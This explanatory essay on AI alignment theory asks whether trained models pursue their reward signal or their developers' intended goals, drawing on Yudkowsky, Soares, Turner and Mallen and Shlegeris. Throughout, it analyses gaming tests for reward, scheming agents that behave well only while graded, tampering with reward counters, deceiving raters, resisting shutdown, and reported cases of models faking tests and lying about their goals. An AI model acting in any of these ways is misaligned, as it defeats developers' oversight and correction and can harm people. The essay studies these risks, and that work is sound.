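# Whether AI models will pursue their training reward, and whether they will pursue what their designers intended

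## Two claims about what training instils

Developers train a modern AI model rather than writing out its behaviour as rules. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the output scores better on some measure. The number that drives these adjustments is the *training signal*. In some kinds of training it is a loss, which the adjustments lower, and in others a reward, which they raise. The developers' *intended goal* is whatever they want the finished model to pursue, whether or not the training signal measures it well.

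People who worry about advanced AI often argue that training will miss its target. They may mean the *loss claim*, that a trained model will not pursue its training signal, or the *intent claim*, that it will not pursue the goal its developers intended. The two are easy to confuse, but the loss claim does not imply the intent claim. A model that pursued its literal reward would already have failed its developers, so the loss claim could be true of a model that turned out exactly as they hoped.

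### How a training signal changes a model

Training a large language model usually starts with pretraining on a huge body of text. The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next (strictly, every token, which is a word or a piece of one). If $w$ is the word that really came next and $\theta$ stands for the weights, the loss is

$$L = -\log p_\theta(w \mid \text{context})$$

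A model's loss is about 1.61 if it gave the right word a probability of 0.2, and about 0.69 if it gave it a probability of 0.5. The training program works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes those changes, and moves on to more text.

The loss claim would be good news about pretraining, because developers do not want a model that desires to predict words. Such a model might have reason to steer its conversations towards dull, repetitive talk, which is easy to predict. Developers use next-word prediction because a model that does it well has had to learn grammar, facts and a good deal about how people reason, and they hope to put those abilities to other uses.

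Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. Now the model acts (it answers a question, say, or works through a programming task) and a *grader* scores the result. The grader may be a set of tests, a human rater, or a reward model, which is a second network that imitates human ratings. A simple version of the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

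Here $a$ is what the model did in situation $s$, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that it would do so, $R$ is the reward, $b$ is the average reward for comparable attempts, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The update makes behaviour more probable if it earned more than the average and less probable if it earned less. The reward enters only as a multiplier on a change to the weights. Nothing in the formula shows the reward to the model or requires the model to have a concept of it.

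The update strengthens whatever inside the network helped to produce the behaviour. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) gives the example of an AI with a circuit that makes it more likely to grab trash when trash is near. If grabbing the trash earns a high reward, training increases that circuit's influence. The influence grows by the same factor whether the circuit is a reflex, a liking for tidy floors or a calculation about what the grader rewards, so long as the AI grabs the trash.

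A model *internalizes* a goal when it comes to pursue it in a way that guides its behaviour in new situations. A model can know about a goal without internalizing it, just as an employee can recite the company's mission statement and work only for the salary. It can also score well in training without internalizing the goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a pneumonia classifier whose answers looked right in training, although it had learned to recognise which hospital took an X-ray rather than the features of the disease.

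Mallen and Shlegeris use "motivation" as a tool for predicting behaviour. In their usage, a model seeks X to the extent that it favours actions it believes will lead to X, which leaves open whether the network contains anything like a desire. Since a model can seek several things at once, both claims seem best read as being about which of them it prioritises when they conflict. Turner (2022) includes a similar qualification in *Reward is not the optimization target* when he states the loss claim for reinforcement learning, writing that trained agents "will not come to intrinsically and primarily value their reward signal".

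### What item 16 asserts

*AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is an influential statement of the loss claim. The essay lists 43 reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence will, by default, kill everyone. According to item 16, even very hard training on an exact loss function "doesn't thereby create an explicit internal representation of the loss function inside an AI" that "continues to pursue that exact loss function in distribution-shifted environments" (situations unlike those of training). As evidence, Yudkowsky cites what he considers the only known case: "Humans don't explicitly pursue inclusive genetic fitness".

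*Inclusive genetic fitness* is an organism's success in passing on its genes, including the copies that relatives carry. *The inclusive fitness controversy* explains that the biologist W. D. Hamilton described it as the sum of the effects of an organism's behaviour on reproductive success, weighted by relatedness. According to *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, natural selection leads organisms to appear designed to maximise it. Yet people use contraception. The *evolution analogy* is the argument that AI training will likewise miss its target, with fitness corresponding to the training signal. There is a separate dispute over how much the human case shows.

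Item 16 is about the loss function. The developers' intentions enter only through the kind of plan Yudkowsky is arguing against, which is to calculate a loss from some simple concept, optimise hard, and expect a model that is perfectly aligned to that concept. The loss claim is enough to rebut that plan, because if a model does not internalize its loss, writing the right goal into the loss does not by itself make the model want that goal. Item 16 leaves open whether the model might come to want it in some other way. Yudkowsky also thinks that training by current methods will miss the intended goal, but he needs other items on the list to argue for that.

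A reader can therefore accept item 16 without accepting much else. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a point-by-point review of the list, marks the item as correct and goes further, saying that modern language models do not seem to be "learning any loss functions at all". Its author finished the review "a lot less impressed" by the essay's arguments as a whole.

### A coding agent with one faulty test

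An example shows how the two claims differ. Mallen and Shlegeris analyse a coding agent that earns reward for passing tests and for pleasing a reward model. In a simpler version, there is no reward model, and the agent must write a function that gives the number of days in February of any year. The developers want working software, and the reward is the share of ten tests that the program passes. Nine tests, on years between 1904 and 2024, are correct. The tenth requires the answer 29 for 1900, because whoever wrote it forgot that 1900 was not a leap year.

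A correct program now earns 0.9, and a program that gets 1900 wrong earns 1.0. Mistakes like this are to be expected. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy observe in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions are rarely perfect and often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means. Passing tests is a means to working software, but this reward function treats it as an end in itself.

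Four agents that could come out of such training may well be impossible to tell apart on tasks where every test is sound, since each has some reason to write a program that passes. Højmark and colleagues point out that models that track the grader behave identically to models that track the developers' intentions whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* extends this point to a wider range of motives.

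The reward agent makes its program return 29 for 1900 because it believes the tests will check for that answer. This is *reward-seeking*, which means choosing actions because of what the model believes its grader rewards. Its behaviour when no one is grading is harder to predict. Højmark and colleagues argue that nothing then ties its behaviour to what the developers intend, since the approval it was tracking is undefined. It might write good programs out of habit, or it might do as little as possible. Mallen and Shlegeris think agents of this broad type are "somewhat likely" to keep following local pressures that resemble those of training, which would make them more controllable than some alternatives, though not safe.

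The software agent aims to produce working software. It writes a program that returns 28, accepts the lower score and, if it can, tells the developers that their tenth test is wrong. It uses tests only as evidence of whether the program works, so it writes the same program when no one is grading, and perhaps some tests of its own.

The paperclip agent wants something else, say as many paperclips as possible in the long run. While it believes that its score decides whether it will have any influence after training, it returns 29. Once no one is grading it, or its grades stop mattering, it writes good software only when that leads to more paperclips. Mallen and Shlegeris call this kind of agent a schemer. By the definition above, it is also reward-seeking for as long as it acts to get a high score. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that their definition does not separate agents that want the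 grader's approval for its own sake from agents that want it as a means. To refute the loss claim, an experiment that finds reward-seeking would therefore also have to show that the model puts reward first.

"Something else" can be as simple as a preference for short programs. An agent with that preference writes the rule "every fourth year" because it is shorter than the true calendar rule. The rule happens to give 29 for 1900, so the agent earns full marks without considering the grader. When no one is grading, it keeps writing short programs, whether or not they work. Earning full marks this way is still *specification gaming*, which means scoring well by a route the designers did not intend, whatever the motive. Seeing a model game its tests therefore does not reveal which of these agents it is.

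The last agent, the mixed agent, cares about working software and also wants tests to pass. When it faces the faulty test, it acts on whichever motive is stronger. When there are no tests to pass, it can act only on its care for working software, so it behaves like the software agent. Mixtures can also vary by context. Mallen and Shlegeris mention a model built by Anthropic researchers that cared about cheating for reward in coding tasks and behaved as intended in chat. No single label fits such an agent well, and it may be the most realistic of these agents.

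| Agent | Reward with the faulty test | Is the loss claim true of it? | Is the intent claim true of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward agent | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Software agent | 0.9 | Yes | No |
| Paperclip agent | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Mixed agent | 0.9 or 1.0 | Yes, unless passing tests always wins | Yes, unless working software always wins |

The only agent the developers would be happy with is also the only one sure to lose reward. If training compares a correct program that scores 0.9 with a wrong one that scores 1.0, the average is 0.95, so the update makes the correct program less probable (a multiplier of −0.05) and the wrong one more probable (+0.05). Mallen and Shlegeris make the general point that where disobeying the developers can earn a higher reward, there is selection pressure against the motives the developers intended. They treat that pressure as one factor among several, partly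 because many current models probably finish training without ever trying the cheats that would have earned a higher reward.

### How the two claims are related

The relation between the claims follows from a single condition, which is that the training signal and the intended goal diverge somewhere. There has to be at least one situation the model could face, like the test on 1900, in which the action that scores best is not the action that best serves the goal. The derivation is short:

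1. A model that puts the signal first takes the best-scoring action in that situation.
2. In doing so it passes over the action that best serves the intended goal, so it does not put the intended goal first.
3. Hence no model puts both first, and any model that puts the intended goal first does not put the signal first.

Step 3 means that the loss claim is true of every model that pursues the intended goal, so the claim is necessary for success. Establishing it therefore cannot by itself show failure. It rules out the reward agent, but not the software agent or the paperclip agent.

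If anything, the loss claim taken alone should make people slightly more hopeful. Write $G$ for "the model pursues the intended goal" and $C$ for "the loss claim is true of the model". Since $G$ implies $C$,

$$P(G \mid C) = \frac{P(G)}{P(C)} \geq P(G)$$

Someone who gave $G$ a 20% chance and $C$ an 80% chance should raise $G$ to 25% after learning only that $C$ is true. In practice, people rarely learn only that. The evidence for $C$ may also suggest that training is bad at instilling any particular goal, which could easily outweigh the small increase.

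An argument from the loss claim to the intent claim needs that suggestion as an extra premise: *a training process that fails to instil its signal will not instil the intended goal either*. The signal takes part in every update, while the developers' wishes reach the model mostly through the signal, so one might expect training that fails to instil the signal to fail to instil those wishes too. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) makes a similar inference. It criticises the common belief that a trained model satisfies its training objective, which it calls the Objective Satisfaction Assumption. Because errors keep models from satisfying their objectives perfectly, it concludes that "we cannot robustly implement the intended goal". That conclusion may be right, but it does not follow from the failure of the assumption alone, because the software agent also fails to maximise its objective, and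 it fails by doing what its developers want.

The case against the premise is that developers' wishes can influence a model in other ways. Developers choose the training data, and *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* points out that a model that has read a great deal of human text may already have concepts such as honesty that its motives could be built from, whereas early humans had no concept of genetic fitness. Mallen and Shlegeris likewise allow that intended motives could start with an advantage if developers make them salient enough.

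One version of the premise, that a model can pursue working software only by putting reward first, is too strong to be useful. Given that reward and working software diverge, no model can put both first. Success would then be impossible whether the loss claim was true or false, so the argument would not need the loss claim.

The derivation does not hold when the training signal matches the designers' intention exactly. If the two rank every available action the same way in every situation the model could meet, pursuing one amounts to pursuing the other. A model that did not pursue the training signal would then not pursue the intended goal either, and the loss claim really would be bad news. An exact loss function in the sense of item 16 does not guarantee such a match, because it can precisely specify the wrong target.

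Yudkowsky argues that rewards from human operators cannot match what the designers intended, because raters make systematic errors and because an agent can also score highly by deceiving or replacing the operators. Correcting the tenth test would not make the reward match exactly either if the agent can edit the file that holds the tests.

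## The case that training will instil neither the reward nor the intended goal

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, accept both the loss claim and the intent claim. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that superhuman AI built with current methods would kill everyone. They defend the two claims in chapter 4, *You Don't Get What You Train For*, and in a set of accompanying online essays. Several items of *AGI Ruin* besides item 16 are also part of this case.

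The case contains three arguments. The argument from the easier case treats human evolution as a simpler version of AI training that failed anyway. The underdetermination argument starts from the fact that many different goals produce the same behaviour in training. The third argument is a dilemma, in which a model is dangerous whether it pursues its reward or something else. Yudkowsky and Soares usually present these arguments together, but the arguments are better assessed separately because an objection to one may not affect the others.

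### The argument from the easier case

On Yudkowsky's account, natural selection had about as easy a target as possible. Inclusive genetic fitness is simple to define, and selection optimised early humans for it "and nothing else", yet humans did not come to want it. Developers who hope for a benevolent AI have a harder target. In item 24 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky calls human values "too weird and complicated" to teach on the first try. In item 22 he denies that alignment has a simple core, let alone one that training could find more easily than evolution could have found a desire for fitness. Selection also measured fitness exactly, whereas a reward is only a rough measure of what developers want. On this argument, if selection failed to make humans want fitness, training will also fail to make an AI want what its developers intend.

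In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, one of the online essays, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why natural selection did not instil the goal of passing on genes. A squirrel that stored nuts as part of a plan to pass on its genes would need a brain that understands winter, food, mating and the links between them. Its ancestors had to survive the winter long before any of them had such a brain, so selection favoured an urge to hide nuts, which works without any understanding. Similarly, humans came to like sugar because sweetness used to be a good sign of nutrition, and genes could much more easily attach pleasure to a taste than to the concept of nutrition. Now that people can make much sweeter food, their liking for sugar leads them to eat things that are bad for them.

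In *A lot of people want kids*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people care little about fitness itself. They note that sperm and egg banks pay their donors, whereas people who wanted to spread their genes would pay the banks. In response to the objection that most people want children, they imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery, makes the child immune to every illness and leaves the child's personality unchanged. They expect that most parents would eventually choose it, which would suggest that parents value their children rather than their genes.

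Yudkowsky and Soares also ran an online poll, which they report in another of the essays, *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to...?* Respondents were asked whether they would pay $1 for a million children around the world to each be born with one of their chromosomes. Since a child inherits 23 chromosomes from each parent, this is the genetic equivalent of about 43,000 ordinary children. (Yudkowsky and Soares divide by 46 and get 21,739.) About 49% of more than 1,500 respondents refused, and at a price of $10,000 only 30% said they would accept. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against taking this too seriously, because the offer came from "a shady superbeing" and Yudkowsky's Twitter followers are an unusual group.

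### The underdetermination argument

The same essay gives the example of an AI trained to paint a barn red. The AI might come to prefer smooth arm movements, approving looks from the owner or bright colours, and Yudkowsky and Soares think a mixture is most likely. Any of these preferences gets the barn painted, but they lead to different behaviour when the AI has new options, such as a brighter colour than red or an easier way to get approving looks. Similarly, the agents that met the faulty test on the year 1900 all wrote good programs as long as the tests were sound.

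A little probability theory makes the argument more exact. *The Standard Analogy* is a fictional dialogue about the evolution analogy between an optimist, Simplicia, and a pessimist, Doomimir. Simplicia mentions the view that training is roughly equivalent to a Bayesian update on the fact that a network with random weights happens to fit the training data. On that view, the odds between two goals $g_1$ and $g_2$ after training on data $D$ are

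$$\frac{P(g_1 \mid D)}{P(g_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(g_1)}{P(g_2)} \times \frac{P(D \mid g_1)}{P(D \mid g_2)}$$

If the two goals lead to the same behaviour throughout training, the last fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. An AI that starts out three times as likely to want approval as to want red barns is still three times as likely to after painting a million barns.

Yudkowsky argues in item 21 that capabilities generalise further than alignment, although many false theories also fit any finite set of observations. When a model has a false belief, it makes bad predictions, the loss goes up, and the next update helps to correct the belief. He thinks questions about how the world works have something like a single answer, so this pressure pushes every capable system towards the same beliefs. Nothing similar corrects a goal that agrees with the loss on the training cases but departs from it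 elsewhere.

Soares calls the point at which this happens the sharp left turn. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, by a member of MIRI's staff writing in a personal capacity, summarises his view that general intelligence is an attractor, a state reached from many different starting points, and that alignment with human interests is not. On this view, a system that reaches general intelligence is also liable to lose alignment properties it had before.

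If Soares is right, good behaviour in today's models is weak evidence about their successors. Asked on the *Clearer Thinking* podcast why helpful chatbots should not give people hope, he replied that an AI that mostly does what you want now may not do so at all once it is smarter. Yudkowsky sees the same pattern in human history. He estimates that farming arrived about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise, and says that even farming did not immediately separate human behaviour from reproductive fitness. Contraception and much other technology came later, in a fast burst.

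However, the formula does not show that the odds were bad to begin with, and Doomimir himself concedes a case in which they are good. He guesses that the shortest program that correctly does modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders, like adding hours on a clock) for all inputs up to a googol ($10^{100}$) would also work for larger inputs, even though vastly many programs are right up to a googol and wrong beyond it. The number of goals that fit the training data therefore matters much less than which of them training tends to find. Yudkowsky's pessimism depends on his view that the intended goal, unlike arithmetic, has no simple core.

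### The dilemma

Items 18 to 20 of *AGI Ruin* argue that it would be a disaster if developers did manage to make a model want its reward. The reward depends on human ratings or sensor readings, and Yudkowsky denies that these are a "reliable perfect ground truth" about whether the model did what people wanted. A model could deceive or replace the raters, and sensors are no safer. To use his example, nobody knows how to score a webcam's picture so that a high score guarantees the safety of people off camera. He thinks a sufficiently powerful model that wanted reward would do best by killing everyone without warning and keeping control of the reward button permanently.

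If the model does not want its reward, it wants something the developers did not choose. In their essay on children, Yudkowsky and Soares consider AIs that care about friendliness roughly as people care about reproductive fitness. They expect such AIs eventually to invent equivalents of birth control for friendliness, and to pursue those instead of friendliness itself.

Someone can argue this way without confusing the loss claim with the intent claim. In items 18 to 20, Yudkowsky is replying to developers who would be content with a model that wanted its reward, which is a different hope from the one he addresses in item 16. He even grants, for the sake of argument, that the loss claim is false. He writes that an AI that strongly optimised its reward signal would kill people "even if it ends up perfectly inner-aligned on that reward signal". He would therefore hold the intent claim whether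 or not he held the loss claim. He regards both the reward agent and the paperclip agent as failures, and it makes little difference to him which one training produces.

### Wording that runs the two claims together

Still, readers can be partly excused for blurring the two claims, because "You Don't Get What You Train For" is true in two different senses. In one sense, the developers of the coding agent trained it to pass ten tests, and in another they trained it to produce working software. The essay with the barn has the same ambiguity. Yudkowsky and Soares write that today's AIs are "trained to act friendly and helpful", which describes the developers' intention, and compare this with evolution having "trained" humans to reproduce, which describes the selection criterion.

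The analogy with evolution makes it easy to conflate the training reward with the intended goal, because evolution has no intentions. Yudkowsky and Soares know that it has none, as their quotation marks show when they write about the kind of squirrel that natural selection "wanted". But fitness then has to stand for both the training reward and the intended goal. In item 16 it corresponds to the loss function, and by the end of the essay on children it corresponds to friendliness, which developers want but no grader measures directly.

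The passage on flattery is the most confusing, because it gives two different accounts of what models learn. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that training often reinforced language models for flattering users, and suggest that the models now have a basic drive to flatter, like the squirrel's urge to hoard. A little later they write that modern AIs are in practice learning to do "whatever makes the humans press thumbs-up" instead of what is good for people. The claim that AIs won't pursue their training reward is true of a model with a basic drive to flatter. It is false, or nearly false, of a model that puts thumbs-up first, because that model has more or less internalized its reward. If a user hated flattery, only the model with the drive to flatter would keep flattering him.

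Either diagnosis supports the claim that models will not pursue what their designers intended, which the argument most depends on. But only a drive to flatter resembles the human case, in which evolution produced other drives instead of the aim of maximizing fitness. Evidence that models seek approval itself therefore counts against the analogy with evolution.

### Whether reward is easier to instil than the intended goal

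The argument from the easier case assumes that a training signal is easier to instil than the intended goal. Otherwise, failing to instil the signal would be only weak evidence about whether training can instil the goal.

The assumption has some support beyond the signal's part in every update. According to item 19 of *AGI Ruin*, current methods can at best align a system with functions of its sense data and rewards, because nobody knows how to make it care about particular things in the world beyond them. *Self-dialogue: Do behaviorist rewards make scheming AGIs?* makes the assumption intuitive with a story about a machine that gives you a cookie whenever some random thing happens, such as a wispy cloud passing overhead. You would want the cookies rather than start to care about wispy clouds, and if you could open the machine and take the cookies without bad consequences, you would.

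But the pessimist who tells this story concludes that an advanced AI will want reward itself, or want to force people to give it reward, which contradicts the loss claim. Anyone who uses the story to support the argument from the easier case has to say that reward is easier to instil than the intended goal but still too hard to instil. That position is consistent but uncomfortable, because whatever makes reward look easy to instil also makes it less likely that training will fail to instil it.

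The book's squirrel example is a more serious problem for the assumption. On its account, selection failed because squirrels had no concept of fitness, or of winter, when they needed a reason to hide nuts, not because fitness was a complicated target. So a target can be simple to define and still very hard to instil if the learner has no grasp of it while being shaped. Language models are in a different position if pretraining has already given them concepts such as honesty, as *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, which is partly a critique of the book, suggests. This does not show that the intended goal is easier to instil than the reward, because models also read about rewards and graders. But it does mean that the relative simplicity of the two definitions cannot settle which is easier.

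Breeding gives another reason to doubt that models will pursue their training reward. As Simplicia points out in *The Standard Analogy*, breeders got loyal dogs without making any dog care about the criteria for selection. Doomimir offers counterexamples, such as breeders who select the hens that lay the most eggs in a coop and get aggressive hens that make their neighbours lay less. Simplicia answers that a breeder who thought carefully about the selection pressure could have predicted this, and that developers can supervise a model in far more detail than selective breeding allows. The examples on both sides seem to be about how well the selection fitted the breeder's purpose, and none suggests that an animal must want the criterion to acquire the trait. Turner goes further and denies that a reward represents a goal for the model to adopt at all.

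Yudkowsky anticipated objections of this type. In item 15 he imagines a reader who says that gradient descent has less of an information bottleneck than evolution. He replies that evolution is the only known case in which an outer optimisation process produced general intelligence, and that alignment broke in that case. His reply gives a reason to take the case seriously, but it does not explain why reward should be easier to instil than what developers want.

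*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* gives a more direct answer. Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI on its way to superintelligence will probably pass through a stage with many shallow drives, like a squirrel's, and carry some of them forward. They add that even if gradient descent could only produce strategic AIs with coherent long-term goals, the training data would be ambiguous, because it fits both being helpful and getting people to call you helpful. They also offer evidence that having a concept doesn't ensure that an AI will act on it. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* they describe ChatGPT feeding the delusions of vulnerable users, although, when asked, it will say that doing so is harmful. It may have been pursuing something other than friendliness or, as they allow, it may have lost access to what it knew six hours into a conversation.

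These are decent replies to the claim that models will be good because they understand goodness, but they do little to support the comparison between reward and the intended goal. The point about ambiguous data repeats the underdetermination argument, and the prediction about shallow drives would be just as worrying if reward and the intended goal were equally hard to instil. The argument from the easier case is probably the weakest part of Yudkowsky and Soares's position, and they could drop it without giving up their conclusion.

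### The model that wants what its developers intended

The dilemma also has a gap, because a model that does not pursue its reward might pursue what its developers intended, as the software agent does. Simplicia objects on roughly these grounds in *The Standard Analogy*. She describes the dilemma as the view that either the loss becomes the model's goal and the model kills you, or nobody can tell what the model will do and it kills you anyway. She thinks people can often predict what a given kind of training will produce and choose the training accordingly.

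Yudkowsky and Soares think it very unlikely that AIs will care about people in the right way, which *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* calls "a narrow target". They acknowledge that the idea of free people getting what they want must come up in an AI's training text, but they guess that AIs will not adopt concepts as preferences merely because they read about them. Doomimir supposes that a survivable future requires 100 bits of information about what the AI should want, in which case a goal drawn at random has a chance of $2^{-100}$, or about $8 \times 10^{-31}$, of being good enough.

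No developer draws goals at random, though. If data and training together supply $k$ of the 100 bits, the chance is $2^{-(100-k)}$, which is about one in $10^{15}$ at $k = 50$ but one in eight at $k = 97$. Doomimir thinks that a lot of effort might supply "a few bits". Simplicia suspects that pretraining on human text supplies a great many, and that the target need not be hit as precisely as he says. They disagree about both $k$ and the figure of 100, and the dilemma does not help settle either.

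*Alignment will happen by default* cites the behaviour of current AIs as evidence that models are already taking on the aims their developers intend, a view its author is "fairly convinced" of. It describes these AIs as really nice and a bit naive, like a very clever 12-year-old, and says they have stayed that way under more and more reinforcement learning. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that after this training a model with almost any set of drives would be nice in ordinary conditions, so the informative cases are the strange ones. Their examples, mostly from 2025, include Claude 3.7 Sonnet faking its way past tests on hard coding problems, an early version of Claude Opus 4 lying about its goals and leaving itself secret notes, and Grok calling itself "MechaHitler".

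The list is good evidence against the view that niceness is robust and easy to instil. It is much less clear that it favours alien drives over a mixture of motives that includes a real but unreliable concern for what users want, because a model with that mixture would also be helpful most of the time and sometimes cheat on tests.

The difficulty also depends on how much training has to instil. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* distinguishes giving an early advanced AI all of our core values from giving it goals just good enough to avoid catastrophe. It rates the first as close to impossible and the second as substantially difficult. Yudkowsky sets a low standard for success in *AGI Ruin*, where he writes that he would accept a powerful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. His remark that human values are too complicated to teach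 on the first try is about instilling all of our values, so it does not by itself show that developers will fail to instil goals good enough to avoid catastrophe.

His argument about the smaller task is different and concerns corrigibility, the property of letting people correct you or shut you down. He thinks corrigibility conflicts with goal-directed reasoning, because an AI can achieve almost nothing once someone has switched it off. Training an AI to allow this would be like training a system on arithmetic until it understood the subject and then asking it to believe, as a special case, that 222 + 222 = 555. The lesson might hold on the training problems but fail on new ones. This could well be the strongest reason to doubt that developers will get even a modest version of what they want, and it doesn't depend on whether the model internalizes its reward.

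## The case that a model can learn good values without pursuing reward

Alex Turner agrees with Yudkowsky that training will not produce a model that puts its reward first, but he doesn't think this is bad news. He thinks a model could learn to care about people without caring much about its reward, and that people overestimate how hard alignment is when they expect the reward to describe what the model should want. Turner, who writes online as TurnTrout, has a PhD in reinforcement learning theory and admits he used to believe trained agents try to maximise reward. He argued against that belief in *Reward is not the optimization target*, extended the argument in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), and applied it to *AGI Ruin* in *Some of my disagreements with List of Lethalities* (2023).

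### What reward does to a network

Turner imagines a person who trains an AI to tidy up by pressing a button each time it puts trash in a trash can. The press is the reward, but Turner prefers to call it a "cognition-updater", since "reward" suggests something the AI must enjoy. While the AI is putting trash away, the active parts of its network mostly concern the trash. One of them might produce a grabbing movement when trash appears near the centre of view. The press strengthens those parts, so the AI becomes more likely to grab trash in similar situations.

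Suppose the AI later becomes clever enough to understand the button and considers pressing it. It can predict that pressing the button would make it press more and tidy less in future. By then its choices depend on a drive to put trash away, so it judges the plan to be bad and leaves the button alone. Turner thinks that agents with most other goals would reason the same way. He expects intelligent agents to have some desire for reward, but a weaker one that seldom decides what they do.

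His collaborator Quintin Pope points out that the AI would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop anyone from using it to change the AI's values. That could be just as dangerous to people, although the AI would be protecting its tidying rather than seeking reward. Turner also considers an AI that hits the button by chance early in training, before it has a settled drive to tidy. Doing so would make the AI more likely to hit the button again, so he advises keeping the button out of reach until the AI can foresee the effect of pressing it.

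If the AI had instead picked up trash from the start because it expected a button press, each press would have strengthened that way of deciding. Training could then have turned it into what Turner calls a *reward optimizer*, an agent that reliably prefers reward without the finished task to the finished task without reward. In 2022 Turner thought this possible but saw no special reason to expect it. He replied that one might as well suppose that an AI working in a blue room puts trash away because it thinks this will make the wall blue.

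A simpler argument, which many people find persuasive, is that training selects agents for high reward and so should produce agents that want reward. Turner answers that training selects equally for whatever always comes with reward. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then it will score the same whether it wants reward, wants to reach the goal or wants to reach red things. Turner uses this point to doubt that an AI will want reward. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point with their barn example, but they use it to doubt that an AI will want what its developers intend.

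His answer works only when reward and the goal coincide in training. When they differ, as in the faulty test on the year 1900, selection does favour the agent that aims at reward.

### A reward that nobody is meant to value

A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may begin by giving it a treat for lifting its front paws off the ground. The treat makes the dog more likely to lift its paws again, which is a step towards standing. The rule "a treat for lifted paws" is a good one for training the dog, even though it doesn't describe what the trainer ultimately wants.

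In his essay on inner and outer alignment, Turner compares a reward function to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. He thinks it is a category mistake to ask whether a reward function matches human values, because a goal ranks outcomes, while a reward function supplies a series of changes to a network. He thinks developers should ask what kind of network those changes will produce. He makes an exception for tasks like chess, where a program can check exactly who has won, so developers can just reward wins and leave the rest to training.

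This view conflicts with a common way of dividing the alignment problem. *Outer alignment* means finding a reward function that would be safe for a model to optimise, and *inner alignment* means getting the model to optimise it. Turner suspects that either task could be harder than alignment itself, and thinks neither is necessary.

Turner's main example is an AI that is supposed to make diamonds. Developers might build a grader that estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce, and then train the AI to want high estimates. That AI would want high estimates rather than diamonds, so it would look for plans that the grader overrates. Turner is 95% confident that any such grader for real-world tasks can be fooled in ways unrelated to what it was supposed to measure.

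He also argues that no physical reward counter could be safe to maximise, because the AI could always raise the number further by altering the counter. Penalties for tampering don't solve this if the AI cares about its average score over a long period. Suppose honest work earns 1 point per step. Tampering costs 100 points on each of the first ten steps, after which the AI controls the counter and awards itself 1,000 points per step. Over 100 steps the honest AI averages 1, while the tampering AI averages

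$$\frac{10 \times (-100) + 90 \times 1000}{100} = 890$$

So Turner and Yudkowsky largely agree about what would happen if a capable model put its reward first. In his reply to *AGI Ruin*, Turner writes that developers don't want such a model "because then it wouldn't value humans". But he never wanted reward to become the model's goal, so the loss claim, if true, doesn't undermine his view. In Yudkowsky's other case, the model wants something besides reward, and Turner thinks it could want something good.

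### How would anyone make a model care about reward?

In item 19 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky complains that nobody knows how to make a model care about anything beyond its sense data and rewards. Turner replies that developers have no reliable way to make it care about those either. On Turner's account, reward strengthens certain computations in a model and so aligns it with whatever those computations were about. For the tidying AI, that would be trash, which is a thing in the world.

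The question is a good reply to the argument from the easier case. That argument depends on reward being easier to instil than the intended goal, and Turner asks what evidence there is for this. The question is a less direct reply to item 16, because Yudkowsky already says there that training does not instil the loss. It also gives no support to optimism, since it may be that nobody knows how to make a model care about either reward or people.

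### Two levers and a planner

Turner added a note to his 2022 essay in September 2023 saying that it deals with *model-free policy-gradient* methods. These methods, such as the update with the multiplier $R - b$, do not require the agent to predict the reward from its actions.

A two-armed bandit, a gambling machine with two levers, shows why the restriction matters. Say the left lever pays 1 and the right lever pays 0. A small network that receives no input picks left with probability $p$, which depends on a single weight $\theta$ through $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. If the levers pay $r_L$ and $r_R$, the average policy-gradient update to $\theta$ is proportional to

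$$p(1-p)(r_L - r_R)$$

The network starts at $p = 0.5$, where this expression equals 0.25, and training pushes it towards the left lever. Suppose training stops at $p = 0.99$ and the owner of the machine then swaps the payoffs. The network keeps choosing left 99% of the time and earns almost nothing, because reward trained it to pull left without making it pursue reward. Even if training resumes, the expression is now only $-0.0099$, so the network starts to unlearn its habit about 25 times more slowly than it began to learn it.

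A planner instead estimates how much reward each lever gives and pulls the one with the higher estimate. If someone tells it about the swap, it can change levers on its next pull. The planner pursues reward because its designers built it to choose whatever it expects to give the most reward.

Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will end up with the best possible policy for its reward function. One such algorithm, value iteration, stores a value for every state and repeatedly applies the rule

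$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a\,[R(s,a) + \gamma V(s')]$$

Here $s'$ is the state that action $a$ leads to, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Turner gives the example of an extremely rewarding drug on the other side of the world. If the drug is worth 1,000 and 100 steps away, and $\gamma$ is 0.99, it adds about 366 to the value of setting off today. Unless something else is worth more, the agent sets off. Turner observes that learning algorithms do not force real people to seek out such a drug. The theorems assume that the agent explores every option, and he argues that a real AI that tried every action even once would soon destroy itself.

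He accepts that AIXI, an idealised planner that considers every computable environment, would maximise its reward, but he denies that real training produces anything close to it. He expects similar conclusions to hold for practical planning systems as for model-free ones, though he suggests that the key factor may be how much of its computation an agent uses to search for good actions as it runs. This qualification matters because developers are trying to build agents that plan well.

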